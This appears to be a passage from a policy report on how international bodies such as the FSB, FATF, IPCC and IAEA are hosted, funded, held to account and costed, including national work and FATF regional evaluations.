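The accounts leave out everything that the BIS provides free, from offices to accountants. The BIS's *Annual Report 2025/26* (2026) allows a rough estimate of part of this. The BIS spent CHF 53.3 million on information technology and CHF 19.2 million on buildings that year. If it spread these costs over its whole workforce of 1,200, plus the 85 people it employs for its guests, the FSB's share would be CHF 2.1 million. If it left out contractors and secondees, the share would be CHF 3.7 million. These services would add 14% to 24% to the FSB's published cost. The estimate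 could be too high, because much of the BIS's technology serves its trading rooms, or too low, because it omits the accountants and personnel staff.

The BIS or the FSB can end their agreement only when a five-year term expires, and must give at least a year's notice. The current term runs to January 2028, so either would have to give notice by January 2027. Otherwise the agreement renews automatically until 2033. The BIS sets a budget framework for each five-year term, and the FSB proposes a budget every year. The FSB's plenary also approves that budget, but the FSB can spend more than the BIS will pay only if other members cover the difference.

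### Where the BIS finds the money

About 200 central banks and other official institutions use the BIS's banking services, and many keep part of their foreign reserves there. The BIS invests these deposits and earns slightly more than it pays the depositors.

The BIS keeps its accounts in special drawing rights (SDR), a unit based on a basket of major currencies and worth about CHF 1.09 on average that year. Deposits averaged SDR 363 billion, and the BIS earned a margin of SDR 870 million on them, or about 0.24%. It made another SDR 587 million by investing its own capital and SDR 23 million from other business. After operating expenses of SDR 462 million, its profit was SDR 1,018 million.

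The BIS's expenses included CHF 17.7 million (SDR 16 million) in direct contributions to three associations it hosts: the FSB and the international bodies for insurance supervisors and deposit insurers. This was less than 2% of its profit. The FSB seems to have received all but about CHF 2.8 million of it, although more than half of the 85 hosted staff work for the other two. Those two charge their members fees, so a body can be hosted by the BIS without relying on it for almost all its funding.

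The central banks that own the BIS ultimately bear the cost of the bodies it hosts. They received a dividend of SDR 221 million for the year, which could have been slightly larger without those bodies, or the BIS could have kept slightly more money. Many central banks pass their profits to their finance ministries, so taxpayers contribute indirectly, without any parliament voting separately on the spending.

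### The four arrangements compared

| Body | Host | Who employs the staff | Who sets the budget | Who could close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSB | BIS | The BIS, apart from a few secondees | The FSB's plenary, within limits agreed with the BIS | The plenary, by consensus; the BIS could withdraw its support at the end of a term |
| Basel Committee | BIS | The BIS, mostly for temporary postings from member agencies | The BIS's board, as part of the bank's own budget | The central bank governors and heads of supervision who oversee it |
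| FATF | OECD | The OECD, apart from secondees | The FATF's members | The FATF's members |
| IPCC | WMO | The WMO | The panel of governments | The WMO and the UN Environment Programme, which created it |

The Basel Committee, the world's main standard-setter for banks, is the most closely tied to its host. It has no legal personality, so it can't sign contracts or own anything, and its secretariat appears on the BIS's organisation chart. The BIS counts the secretariat's cost among its ordinary expenses, so outsiders can't tell how much the Committee costs to run. Even so, the BIS does not write the Committee's standards. The committees it hosts have their own governance and reporting lines, and the Basel Committee answers to central bank governors and heads of supervision from its member countries.

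The FATF works in the OECD's buildings but is not part of the OECD. The FATF's members pay for its secretariat, and the OECD handles the money and the employment contracts. An OECD member that does not belong to the FATF, such as Latvia, has no vote on the FATF's budget or its grey list.

The IPCC also has its own money, in a trust fund that the WMO manages. The fund pays the WMO CHF 300,000 a year for administration, about 4% of the fund's 2025 spending. The UN Secretariat normally charges 13% to run a trust fund, so the IPCC's hosting terms are generous.

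### Why hosts agree, and what guests cannot easily buy

Hosting gives the BIS influence and gives central bankers a reason to keep coming to Basel. In 1944 the Bretton Woods conference recommended that governments liquidate the BIS, which survived by making itself useful to central banks. Hosting the bodies that write financial rules is one way it stays useful. The BIS is also a member of the FSB, and its researchers work alongside the staff of the bodies it hosts.

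Several people hold posts at both the BIS and the bodies it hosts. In April 2026 the BIS's 18-member board included Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, who chaired the FSB, and Erik Thedéen, governor of Sweden's central bank, who chaired the Basel Committee. The board therefore knows what the hosted bodies need, and their chairs help to oversee the bank that pays for them.

The other hosts have simpler reasons for hosting. The OECD works on tax evasion and bribery, which overlap with money laundering, and the FATF's members cover the secretariat's costs. The WMO helped to create the IPCC, and the weather services of many WMO members supply the data that climate scientists use.

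For a small body, the host's legal status may be worth more than the free offices. Switzerland does not tax the BIS salaries of FSB staff, because the BIS has an agreement with the Swiss government. A new association with 38 employees would have to negotiate its own privileges, set up a pension scheme and persuade officials from other countries to move to a new employer, whereas a hosted body can start work at once.

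### Does paying the bills buy influence?

The BIS describes the FSB as an independent association with no direct reporting link to the bank. The FSB's articles, as amended in June 2025, require its secretary general to serve only the FSB (FSB, 2025). But the BIS employs him and most of his staff, and it could end nearly all of the FSB's funding by giving notice.

The BIS has funded the FSB steadily, and there is no public case of it using that money to change an FSB decision. The accounts attached to PwC's *Report of the auditor to the Plenary on the financial statements 2024/2025* show that the FSB's costs rose from CHF 13.0 million to CHF 15.6 million in one year, and that the BIS paid for the whole increase. The IPCC has 195 potential donors and no dominant funder today, yet its income has fallen far below its spending. One committed host with a reliable profit has so far been a safer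 source of money than many governments that can each decide not to pay.

Losing its host would disrupt the FSB, but its members could afford to fund it themselves. Its published costs, split equally among the 25 member jurisdictions, would come to about CHF 600,000 each a year. Finding a new employer for the staff within a year would be harder.

Central banks may also influence the bodies the BIS hosts in a less obvious way. Secretariat staff choose what goes into a first draft, and those who work in the central banks' building and on their contracts may come to see finance as central bankers do. The FSB's articles list 58 national and European authorities as members, of which 25 are central banks or monetary authorities. The other 33 are finance ministries, supervisors, securities regulators and the European Commission, none of which has a vote in the BIS. More than half of the BIS's member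 central banks, meanwhile, help to fund the FSB without having a seat on it.

A dispute over asset managers offers some evidence on how much it matters that the BIS hosts the FSB. In 2014 and 2015 the FSB considered treating the largest investment funds and fund managers much as it treats the largest banks, as possible threats to the whole financial system. Central bankers, whose institutions own the BIS, were generally more worried about these firms than the securities regulators who supervise them. The industry and several securities regulators objected, and in July 2015 the FSB put the plan aside. The central bankers did not get their way, probably because the FSB decides by consensus, which lets other members hold up a decision even though the BIS pays the staff.

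Countries outside the FSB have less protection. New Rules for Global Finance, a campaign group, put membership first among the problems it saw in the FSB's governance in its *Global Financial Governance & Impact Report 2013* (2013). About 70 other jurisdictions can now discuss the FSB's work through six regional groups, but they have no part in its decisions. Of the secretariat's staff, 72% come from Europe and 14% from Asia, although the Asia-Pacific region supplies 60% of the BIS's currency deposits. The region that provides most of the bank's deposits therefore has a small share of the jobs that the bank's profits pay for, though its depositors are not donors to the FSB, since they go to the BIS for safety and a fair return.

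China, India and Saudi Arabia belong to the FATF but not to the OECD, so basing the FATF at the OECD also reinforces the complaint that rich countries run it. However, those three countries have the same voice in the FATF's plenary as any OECD member, and the OECD's governing council does not decide who goes on the grey list.

### Bodies that are hard to sue

The FSB is a Swiss association, the legal form that many choirs and sports clubs use. Under the *Swiss Civil Code* (1907), a non-commercial association becomes a legal person once its written articles show that it intends to be one. The FSB's articles limit its liability to its assets, and it has none. Its members are not liable for its debts and can leave at any time. The BIS has promised only "reasonable efforts" to support the FSB if it is sued.

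The FATF has even less legal personality. In 2017 the G20 welcomed work on making it a legal person, but its open-ended 2019 mandate left it a task force, based on a text that creates no legal rights or obligations. A separate legal identity would have let the FATF sign its own contracts and given governments and companies a clearer party to sue.

The usual defence is that neither body issues binding decisions, so there is nothing for a court to overturn. This is convincing for the FSB, whose recommendations have no effect until a national authority adopts them, and people can challenge that authority at home. It is much less convincing for the FATF, because a listing can cost a country a noticeable share of its foreign capital before any legislature acts. The country can argue its case in the plenary, but it cannot appeal to an independent tribunal.

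### Who holds them to account?

The FSB's charter makes it accountable beyond its own members mainly through publications and reports to the G20. In the year to March 2026 it released 32 publications and held one public consultation, which drew nine public responses. Its staff meet national and international legislatures on request, but no parliament can summon the FSB as it could its own finance minister.

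In its *Report of the auditor to the Plenary on the financial statements 2025/2026*, PwC found that the FSB's accounts gave a true and fair view. It charged CHF 23,000 for the audit. PwC also audited the BIS, which funds the FSB, that year. An audit can establish that the FSB recorded its costs correctly under accounting rules, which allow it to leave out the free services it receives, but it does not judge whether the FSB's reports were worth the money.

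FSB members reply that the officials who negotiate its standards are themselves accountable. A finance minister can lose office over a bad agreement, and most central bank governors have to explain themselves to a parliament. This is a reasonable answer for national rules, because lawmakers can refuse what their regulators have agreed. The EU, for example, has kept its exemption for derivatives despite more than a decade of criticism from the Basel Committee. But lawmakers usually see a standard only after the negotiations are over, when changing it means breaking with the other members.

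## What do these bodies cost once national work is counted?

The cost of a network body's work includes help that never passes through its accounts. Neither the IPCC nor the FATF publishes enough to calculate that cost exactly, but head counts and some stated assumptions allow a low and a high estimate.

### Four layers of cost

full cost = published budget + host's free services + secondees + national work

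national work = the sum, over all roles, of people × time × full cost per person

Time is measured as a share of a working year. The full cost of employing someone is their salary plus the pension, office and other overheads that the employer pays. National work also includes travel and meeting venues that governments pay for themselves.

Each cost should be counted in only one layer, but costs can move between layers. In 2025 the IPCC's Trust Fund paid the WMO CHF 300,000 for administration, computers and utilities. The budget that the IPCC (2025) prepared for its Lima session doubled this to CHF 600,000 for 2026 because the fund was starting to pay for services that the WMO had provided free, so the published cost rose without any increase in work.

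The estimates below count national work only if it would stop when the international body closed. If the FATF closed, ministries would stop preparing for its evaluations, but banks would go on checking their customers because national law requires it. The estimates therefore leave out what banks spend on compliance. An inspectorate that enforced the same rules would impose the same costs on banks, so including them wouldn't help in choosing between the two designs. They would also be far larger than all the other costs. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software, has put them at more than $200 billion a year worldwide.

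### What the biodiversity panel counted

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) does for biodiversity roughly what the IPCC does for climate, and it has estimated the value of its volunteers' work. Its *Financial and budgetary arrangements for the Platform* (2021) assumes that each expert worked unpaid for 10% to 20% of the year, at an annual salary of $52,000. With 533 experts in 2019 and 498 in 2020, that comes to between $5.4 million and $10.7 million for the two years combined.

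Governments and institutions gave other help worth $3.4 million in those two years. This included an officer lent by the UN Environment Programme, whose time IPBES valued at $180,600 a year, and a support unit in Norway, at $300,000. Cash income was $11.1 million. The total comes to between $19.9 million and $25.2 million, about twice the cash income.

That estimate is probably too low. It uses an average academic salary across 28 countries, adjusted for local prices, from a book published in 2012. The salary figure leaves out pensions and office costs, and the count of people leaves out outside reviewers and government delegates. IPBES separately reports $59.5 million of research and training that it says it "catalysed", most of it European research on biodiversity. Universities would probably have done much of that work anyway.

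### One climate assessment

The estimate for the IPCC covers the five years from 2025 to 2029, when authors are due to write the three main reports and the synthesis.

The largest unknown is how long authors work. In April 2025 the InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies, told candidates that a coordinating lead author, who runs a chapter, should expect to give two and a half to three months over three years. Four week-long meetings would take one month of that. In a second guide that May, the InterAcademy Partnership (2025) gave no total and warned that authors might have to work full time while assembling drafts. The low case below uses three months for every author. The high case uses IPBES's upper figure of 20% of the working year for three years, which is just over seven months.

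Some evidence favors the higher figure. According to Gulf News' *234 scientists spent years working on United Nations report for free*, two scientists who helped write the 2021 report on the physical science had spent hundreds of hours in virtual meetings. If that meant 300 hours, the meetings alone would fill about two months of full-time work. The pandemic had moved all their meetings online, though, so their experience may not be typical.

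The 664 experts, who include review editors, come from 111 countries, according to the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre's *Red Cross Red Crescent joins author line-up for IPCC's 7th global assessment* (2025). If editors make up the same share as in the 2021 report, about 100 of the experts are editors and 564 are authors. The InterAcademy Partnership's April guide puts editors' work at 15 to 20 days a year, and the table assumes two years at that rate.

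Authors also recruit specialists to write short passages. *IPCC Working Group I Sixth Assessment Report Authors' Survey* (Connors, Pirani and colleagues, 2023) counts 615 of these contributing authors for the 2021 report, of whom 439 were not already authors of one of the three main reports. At 439 per report, three reports would need about 1,300. The table also includes an assumed 50 chapter scientists, who assist the author teams.

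The number of comments is a better measure of reviewers' work than the number of reviewers. The IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026) show that more than 4,500 experts registered to review the first draft of a special report on cities and made just over 30,000 comments, or about seven each. The three main reports of the last assessment drew about 200,000 comments.

The same document reports 224 delegates from 90 countries at the four-day session in Lima. The table assumes ten sessions of that size, plus time for travel and preparation. It also assumes that each of those 90 governments has a focal point, an official who, according to the UK government's *Contributing to the IPCC* (2025), nominates experts and coordinates the government's input.

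| Role | Number | Time, low case | Time, high case | Person-years, low | Person-years, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 564 | 3 months each | 20% of three years | 141 | 338 |
| Review editors | 100 | 30 days each | 40 days each | 14 | 18 |
| Contributing authors | 1,300 | 5 days each | 15 days each | 30 | 89 |
| Chapter scientists | 50 | 6 months each | 18 months each | 25 | 75 |
| Reviewers | 200,000 comments | 15 minutes a comment | 1 hour a comment | 29 | 118 |
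| Chair and six co-chairs | 7 | Half time for five years | Full time for five years | 18 | 35 |
| Rest of the bureau | 27 | 10% of five years | 20% of five years | 13 | 27 |
| Delegates | 224 a session | 8 days a session | 15 days a session | 81 | 153 |
| Focal points | 90 | 10% of five years | 25% of five years | 45 | 113 |
| Total | | | | 396 | 966 |

A person-year costs CHF 60,000 in the low case, roughly IPBES's salary figure adjusted for inflation, and CHF 150,000 in the high case, closer to the full cost of a senior scientist in western Europe.

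The remaining items need a few more assumptions:

- The WMO pays the secretary of the IPCC and provides offices, and the UN Environment Programme pays the deputy secretary. The two posts cost CHF 250,000 to 350,000 a year each, and the offices and other free services CHF 150,000 to 400,000.
- A working group's support unit costs CHF 1 million to 2 million a year. Japan sent the IPCC CHF 990,930 in 2024 for the unit that works on emissions accounting.
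- Authors and delegates make about 2,700 trips that the Trust Fund does not pay for, at CHF 2,000 to 4,000 each. The higher figure is the secretariat's own standard cost for a trip.
- Host governments spend CHF 200,000 to 300,000 on each of ten sessions and CHF 50,000 to 150,000 on each of 12 author meetings. France gave IPBES $265,000 towards a plenary in Paris, and Colombia gave $325,000 towards one in Medellín.

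| CHF million, 2025–2029 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Published budget: actual and planned Trust Fund spending | 39.8 | 39.8 |
| Host's free services | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Secondees: the deputy secretary | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| National work: people's time | 23.8 | 144.9 |
| National work: support units | 15.0 | 30.0 |
| National work: travel | 5.4 | 10.8 |
| National work: hosting meetings | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| Total | 89.9 | 235.9 |

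The assessment therefore costs about two to six times what the Trust Fund spends. The table may count a small part of the support units' cost twice, because the fund's revised 2025 budget included CHF 620,575 for the unit in Malaysia. However, the table also leaves out volunteers' writing for the cities report and on emissions accounting, which lowers the total, even though the fund pays for meetings on both.

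The cost of people's time depends about as much on pay as on hours. Raising only the cost of a person-year increases the total from CHF 24 million to CHF 59 million, and raising only the hours increases it to CHF 58 million. A good survey of authors' hours would therefore settle about half of the uncertainty. It would have to allow for dropouts, since Connors and colleagues, whose survey drew replies from 152 of the 234 authors and editors, found that some authors stop contributing and leave the others with more to do. Counting every listed author therefore overstates how many people are working and understates how much work each remaining author does.

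### One FATF evaluation

Governments rarely publish how much they spend preparing for an evaluation. The figures here are for a medium-sized country, and all the numbers of people and days are assumptions.

The FATF has a budget of EUR 15.4 million and 86 staff, or EUR 179,000 per person. One evaluation takes one to two person-years of secretariat work. About an eighth of the staff were secondees a year earlier, so the governments that lend them pay for that share of the staff. The FATF's members pay for what the OECD provides, so there are no free services from the host to add. A person-year in a national agency costs EUR 70,000 in the low case and EUR 150,000 in the high case.

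| Item | Low case | High case | EUR thousand, low | EUR thousand, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published budget: secretariat staff | 1 person-year, less secondees | 2 person-years, less secondees | 158 | 316 |
| Secondees | An eighth of the above work | An eighth of the above work | 21 | 42 |
| Lent assessors | 6 people for 3 months | 8 people for 6 months | 105 | 600 |
| Outside reviewers | 3 people for 10 days | 4 people for 20 days | 10 | 55 |
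| The assessed country | A core team of 3 for 18 months, and 100 officials for 10 days | A core team of 6 for two years, and 200 officials for 20 days | 633 | 4,527 |
| Plenary | 300 delegates for half a day, and 40 delegations reading for 2 days | 500 delegates for a day, and 60 delegations reading for 5 days | 73 | 545 |
| Assessors' travel | EUR 5,000 each | EUR 10,000 each | 30 | 80 |
| Total | | | 1,030 | 6,165 |

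An FATF evaluation therefore costs between EUR 1 million and EUR 6 million. The assessed country pays 61% to 73% of the total, and the FATF's own budget covers 5% to 15%. The lent assessors, the visible part of peer review, account for 10% in both cases.

The country's share is also the least certain, because a government without good statistics on prosecutions and seizures has to collect them first. Some of this preparation is useful, since a ministry that learns how many laundering cases its police have lost may try to fix the problem. The estimate excludes the cost of passing laws and hiring staff to get a better grade, because the evaluation is meant to prompt such changes.

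### The same count for the IAEA

IAEA safeguards cost about 11 times the FATF's published budget, but national work and free services support both bodies, and a fair comparison has to count them.

Every country under full safeguards has to keep a national system of accounts for its nuclear material and report to the IAEA. National officials also accompany the agency's inspectors. More than twenty governments run support programmes that develop equipment, train inspectors or analyse samples, and some lend experts at no charge. Governments give extra money for particular projects, and Austria charges the international organisations in Vienna only a symbolic rent.

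Governments would want to know where their plutonium was even if the IAEA closed, so by the test used for the banks, only reporting to the agency, escorting its inspectors and the support programmes count. The estimate assumes that 75 countries have enough nuclear material to need a permanent team of four to ten people, costed at the same rates as for the FATF. It also includes EUR 10 million to 30 million a year for the support programmes, 15 million to 35 million in voluntary contributions, 5 million to 12 million for lent experts and 3 million to 8 million for free rent. All of these figures are assumptions.

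The FATF comparison has to cover the whole network, which carries out about 33 evaluations a year, so it adds nine regional secretariats at an assumed cost of EUR 1 million to 3 million each. The comparison leaves out the time governments spend writing FATF rules or sitting on the IAEA's board.

| EUR million a year | FATF network, low | FATF network, high | IAEA safeguards, low | IAEA safeguards, high |
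|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published budgets, with voluntary money | 24.4 | 42.4 | 187.4 | 207.4 |
| Host's free services | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| Secondees | 1.4 | 1.4 | 5.0 | 12.0 |
| National work | 28.1 | 191.6 | 31.0 | 142.5 |
| Total | 53.9 | 235.4 | 226.4 | 369.9 |

With national work counted, the IAEA's inspectorate costs about four times as much as the FATF's network if the low estimates for both are right, and about one and a half times as much if the high estimates are. If the FATF's high estimate and the IAEA's low estimate are right, the two cost about the same. The FATF's network is probably cheaper, but the gap is much smaller than the one between the published budgets.

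The money also pays for different work. The IAEA's own staff visit nuclear sites every year, whereas the FATF and its partners evaluate only about a sixth of their members each year, each with a visit of about two weeks. An FATF with inspectors in banks would cost far more than either total, because there are many more banks than nuclear facilities.

### What is saved, and who pays the rest

Some of the saving from borrowing people is real, roughly CHF 50 million over five years, because most of them earn less than international staff in Geneva. The IPCC's 2026 budget has CHF 2.5 million for a dozen permanent secretariat staff, or about CHF 200,000 each. At that rate, the volunteers' 396 person-years in the low case above would cost CHF 79 million instead of CHF 24 million, and the high case would cost CHF 193 million instead of CHF 145 million.

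Permanent staff would also work faster, which reduces the saving. Connors and colleagues report that 63% of the 2021 report's authors and editors were new to the IPCC, and many wanted training earlier. But a permanent staff could hardly match the range of the volunteers, whom the bureau chose from nearly 4,000 candidates. A network is also more flexible, because it can have hundreds of authors for three years and none the year after, whereas an employer would have to keep paying them.

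National governments and universities bear the rest of the cost, which is between CHF 47 million and CHF 191 million for the IPCC's climate assessment. A university that lends a professor gains prestige but loses some teaching or research. No finance ministry sees the total, so nobody has to decide whether it is worth paying.

This way of sharing costs is harder on poor countries than the IAEA's, which charges rich members more for the regular budget. In the FATF network, a country's largest cost is its own preparation, which does not shrink in proportion to its economy. A core team of three is a minor expense for Germany but could be most of a small island's financial crime unit. The IPCC helps by paying for travel, and it supported 251 participants at the first joint meeting of authors in Paris. It does not pay for their time, and 105 of its 195 member governments sent no delegate to Lima.

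### When a government stops lending people

After NASA cancelled the contract for staff supporting the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions, the panel added a line to its 2025 budget for the group's other support unit, in Malaysia. Australia paid CHF 96,219 towards that unit, and Germany gives it support in kind. So the common fund, which was shrinking, took on part of the cost of work that one government had funded outside the panel's accounts.

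IPBES now faces a similar loss. Many members at its February 2026 meeting expressed disappointment that the United States intended to withdraw, and stressed that the platform must still be able to work (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026). The United States gave IPBES $497,000 in 2020, 14% of what governments paid that year. Other donors could cover that amount, but federal scientists who know particular ecosystems would be harder to replace if they could not take part through a university.

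The FATF network needs roughly 200 to 260 assessors a year, if each of its 33 evaluations uses six to eight. Most assessors serve only once, so the network is always recruiting and can absorb the loss of one country. In June 2022, eight months before suspending Russia, the FATF barred it from supplying assessors and reviewers, and evaluations continued. Losing several large members would be more serious, because experienced financial investigators are scarce and the remaining governments would each have to lend more of them.

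The IAEA employs its own inspectors, so it does not lose any when a government closes its support programme. But the United States is responsible for about a quarter of the regular budget, and when a contributor of that size pays late, the shortage affects every planned inspection. The United States is at least legally obliged to pay, whereas no government is obliged to lend the IPCC a scientist.

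## Can the standards reach countries that have no capable regulator?

About four in five of the jurisdictions that have promised to apply the FATF's rules are not FATF members and have no vote on those rules. They take part through nine regional bodies. A government joins the body for its region, commits to the 40 Recommendations and lets officials from neighbouring countries evaluate it. Partly as a result, almost every country now has a law against money laundering, but far fewer have the police, prosecutors and bank supervisors to enforce it.

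| Regional body | Area | Secretariat | Members, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| APG | Asia and the Pacific | Sydney | 42 |
| CFATF | The Caribbean and nearby states | Port of Spain | 24 |
| EAG | Russia, China, India, Belarus and Central Asia | Moscow | 9 |
| ESAAMLG | Eastern and southern Africa | Dar es Salaam | 20 |
| GABAC | Central Africa | Libreville | 7 |
| GAFILAT | Latin America | Buenos Aires | 18 |
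| GIABA | West Africa | Dakar | 17 |
| MENAFATF | Middle East and North Africa | Manama | 21 |
| MONEYVAL | European states, mostly outside the FATF | Strasbourg | 33 |

Some countries belong to both the FATF and a regional body. Australia is a permanent co-chair of the APG, and the other co-chair changes about every two years, according to Japan's Ministry of Finance (2025). Russia lost its place at FATF meetings in 2023 but kept its full rights in the EAG, whose secretariat is in Moscow.

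### Staff, money and time

The FATF has about two staff per member, while the regional bodies for which figures are available have little more than half a person per member. APG's *Role and Responsibilities of the Secretariat* lists 26 permanent staff for 42 members. MONEYVAL's *Annual Report for 2024* (2025) lists 18 staff for 33 members, including six officials on loan from governments. Five of the six came from countries or territories that MONEYVAL evaluates.

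At the FATF's cost of EUR 179,000 a year per staff member, the APG's secretariat would cost EUR 4.7 million a year and MONEYVAL's EUR 3.2 million. These figures are rough because pay in Sydney and Strasbourg differs from pay in Paris. But they suggest that the EUR 1 million to 3 million allowed for each regional secretariat in the comparison with the IAEA is too low for the larger ones.

The regional bodies get their money from different sources. MONEYVAL is a committee of the Council of Europe, the Strasbourg-based human rights organisation, which pays for its core staff. MONEYVAL also asks its members for voluntary contributions, but only Romania made one in 2024. GIABA belongs to ECOWAS, the West African economic community, which funds it. The APG collects dues from its members, and the Australian Federal Police hosts its secretariat.

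Richer governments also pay for evaluations of poorer ones. According to *UK support to Caribbean Financial Action Task Force*, from Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO), the British Treasury pays for extra CFATF staff to assess the group's developing members. Britain has its own interest in these evaluations, because several of its overseas territories belong to the CFATF.

MONEYVAL expects its new round of evaluations to take about seven and a half years, compared with the six that the FATF planned. MONEYVAL's assessors visited Latvia in 2024 and three more countries in 2025, and it planned four visits for 2026. That leaves 25 for the six years to the end of 2032, or slightly more than four a year. MONEYVAL's *70th Plenary Meeting* (2025) describes the secretariat as "highly under-resourced". It also records that Lithuania asked to postpone its evaluation because it will hold the EU presidency,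 so MONEYVAL considered handing the job to the World Bank or swapping Lithuania's place with Ukraine's. The APG has started a pilot programme in which members lend it staff to help complete the round.

### How the FATF checks regional reports

If each regional body graded in its own way, a rating of "substantial" might mean something different in the Caribbean than in Europe. The FATF therefore sends some experts from its members on regional evaluations, as it did in Latvia. It also appoints two of its members to attend MONEYVAL's meetings. MONEYVAL has five independent experts who check drafts. Most are former insiders, including a former head of its secretariat and a former member of the FATF secretariat.

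Latvia's report was delayed by the last check, which lets delegations object after a plenary has adopted a report. In December 2025 MONEYVAL's chair told members that the report was still unpublished because two FATF delegations had raised concerns about its treatment of asset recovery, where the assessors had been generous. It came out two months later with the top grade for asset recovery, and outsiders can't tell whether the objectors changed their minds or gave way.

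Regional plenaries sometimes lower grades themselves. At the same December meeting, MONEYVAL's members cut Serbia's grade for its confiscation laws from largely compliant to partially compliant because Serbia could not confiscate assets without a conviction.

These checks are also easier to apply to countries with plenty of evidence. The APG's members adopted its first three reports of the new round in July in Brunei (APG, 2026), and all three were joint evaluations with the FATF. Such evaluations cover countries that belong to both bodies, so they show little about how the new method will treat the weakest states.

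### Laws without the means to apply them

MONEYVAL's last round of evaluations showed a clear gap between law and practice, even in a region with working courts and tax offices. Its members afterwards received 193 upgrades to their technical grades and only nine downgrades. But only one of the 33 received either of the two best effectiveness grades for supervising banks and other firms. Only one did so for prosecuting money laundering, and 11 were rated low.

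By the time of the assessors' visits, 18 of the 33 countries had set up registers of who really owns companies. Most registers were incomplete, and the authorities had weak means of checking whether the entries were true.

Countries also get credit for new laws sooner than for results. A country can ask for a better technical grade between evaluations, but its effectiveness grades normally stand until the next evaluation. A minister who wants to show progress within a term of office will therefore start with legislation.

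Most effectiveness grades in the poorest countries are low. The political scientist Jason Sharman has offered the best-known explanation of why governments adopt rules they cannot apply. In a 2008 article in *International Studies Quarterly*, he argued that developing countries adopted anti-money-laundering policies for reasons other than having seen them work. Some acted because a blacklist had damaged their reputation with foreign investors and banks. Others feared looking worse than competing financial centres, or copied what respectable states were supposed to have. Governments can have these motives even if the law does not reduce crime, or if the country has little money laundering. International organisations also publish model laws, which make copying easy.

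The case of Nauru, a Pacific island with about 12,000 people, shows the effects and limits of outside pressure. In the 1990s it licensed about 400 offshore banks that existed only on paper, and a good deal of Russian money passed through them. The FATF blacklisted Nauru in 2000 and removed it from the list in 2005, after it had abolished the banks and passed new laws. Later, after its state bank failed, Nauru had no bank at all for several years, though it still had to maintain laws on how banks should check their customers. An Australian bank opened an agency there in 2015.

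Abolishing the paper banks was easy, because the government only had to stop issuing licences. Supervising real banks, tracing assets and prosecuting launderers require specialists, and a small state may not have enough cases to keep them in practice. A weak state can therefore comply fairly well with a rule against doing something, but much less well with one that requires years of skilled investigation.

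Differences in staffing affect even who attends the meetings. The trip report by 蘇, 葉 and colleagues (2025) lists 20 officials from seven Taiwanese agencies who went to the APG's week-long annual meeting in Tokyo. A small island country might have no more than 20 people working on financial crime in total.

Sharing a regulator solves part of the problem. The Eastern Caribbean Central Bank supervises the banks of eight small states and territories, and one commission does the same for eight West African countries. Such a body can afford specialists that no member could employ alone. But each state still needs its own police, prosecutors and courts, and the grades tend to be worst for these.

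### The cost to people with no part in laundering

Regulators call it de-risking when banks drop whole groups of customers instead of checking them one by one. BIS researchers found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments grew. The decline was steeper in countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money. The FATF's rules roughly imply that banks should notice these weaknesses, but low profits also drove banks away, and honest customers lost services along with criminals.

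Remittances to Somalia came close to a crisis for this reason. The country had almost no working banks, and Somalis abroad sent home about $1.3 billion a year through money transfer firms. Barclays moved to close the accounts of many such firms in 2013. In February 2015 a Californian bank that handled most of the transfers from the United States closed the Somali firms' accounts too. Money kept flowing by other routes, some less visible to the authorities, which defeats the purpose of the rules.

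The FATF's Recommendation 8 tells governments to protect non-profit organisations from terrorist financiers, and some governments used it to justify restricting organisations they disliked. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, an American group that represents charities, about two-thirds of US non-profits working abroad reported trouble with their banks, such as delayed transfers or closed accounts. Aid workers in conflict areas then have to carry cash, which is more dangerous and harder to trace.

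In response, the FATF rewrote Recommendation 8 in 2016 and again in 2023, so that governments should restrict only the non-profits that are at risk. In 2025 it strengthened Recommendation 1, on matching controls to risk, issued guidance on when banks can use simpler checks, and updated its instructions to assessors accordingly. The FATF presents the 2025 changes as a way to help the estimated 1.4 billion people without a bank account. It also agreed a procedure for cases in which a country misuses the rules to restrict charities, including cases that come up during an evaluation. Regional bodies could join that procedure or set up a copy of it, and MONEYVAL chose to join in December 2025.

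These changes will probably influence governments more than banks. An assessor can now criticise a country for being too strict, which gives its regulator a reason to permit simpler checks. But correspondent banks abroad still fear fines from their own regulators. Where commercial banks do not want to stay, a government may have to step in. When the Australian bank in Nauru decided to leave, Australia arranged in a 2024 treaty for a larger one to replace it.

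### Who pays for the help

Seven of the APG's 26 staff work on technical assistance (training, advice and help with drafting laws), the same number as work on evaluations. New Zealand pays for four of these staff, and those four serve only the Pacific islands. Canada has given the APG a voluntary contribution for training assessors and supporting members. At the APG's forum in July 2026, 26 members held 31 meetings with 13 donors and other providers of assistance.

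The IMF has a trust fund for this work, financed by donor governments, and its report to them (IMF, 2025) shows how the money is divided between regions and income groups. The World Bank, the UN's drugs and crime office and the EU also run programmes. The IMF can go beyond advice by making reforms against money laundering a condition of some loans, as in Argentina and Ukraine. A government without a functioning regulator may respond more to its lender than to its neighbours.

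Some of the most useful help comes from countries that have recently got off the grey list. APG (2026) reports that officials from two such countries, Mongolia and Pakistan, were among the trainers on a course at Malaysia's central bank. In the Caribbean, the CFATF devoted its entire November 2025 plenary to training, according to Yates (2025).

The people who give advice can also end up judging the results. The Council of Europe, for example, has a division that helps governments apply the standards on which MONEYVAL grades them. MONEYVAL lets its independent experts advise a member only in exceptional cases and with approval, and then bars them from discussions about that member. The rule is sensible, but in a small field the same specialists will keep meeting. The effect of the training is also hard to judge, since countries that receive it are usually under pressure from the FATF at the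 same time.

### Consulting outsiders without grading them

The Financial Stability Board takes a gentler approach to the 70 non-member jurisdictions it consults. In 2011 it set up six regional consultative groups for them, covering the Americas, Asia, Europe, the former Soviet states, the Middle East and North Africa, and sub-Saharan Africa. An FSB member and a non-member co-chair each group. Officials discuss risks in their region and comment on the FSB's plans, but the groups do not evaluate countries or grade them on whether they follow the FSB's recommendations.

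The FSB once came close to the FATF's approach. After the financial crisis, it checked whether important financial centres, including non-members, shared information with foreign regulators. In November 2011 it named Libya and Venezuela as non-cooperative. It has not made this a regular practice.

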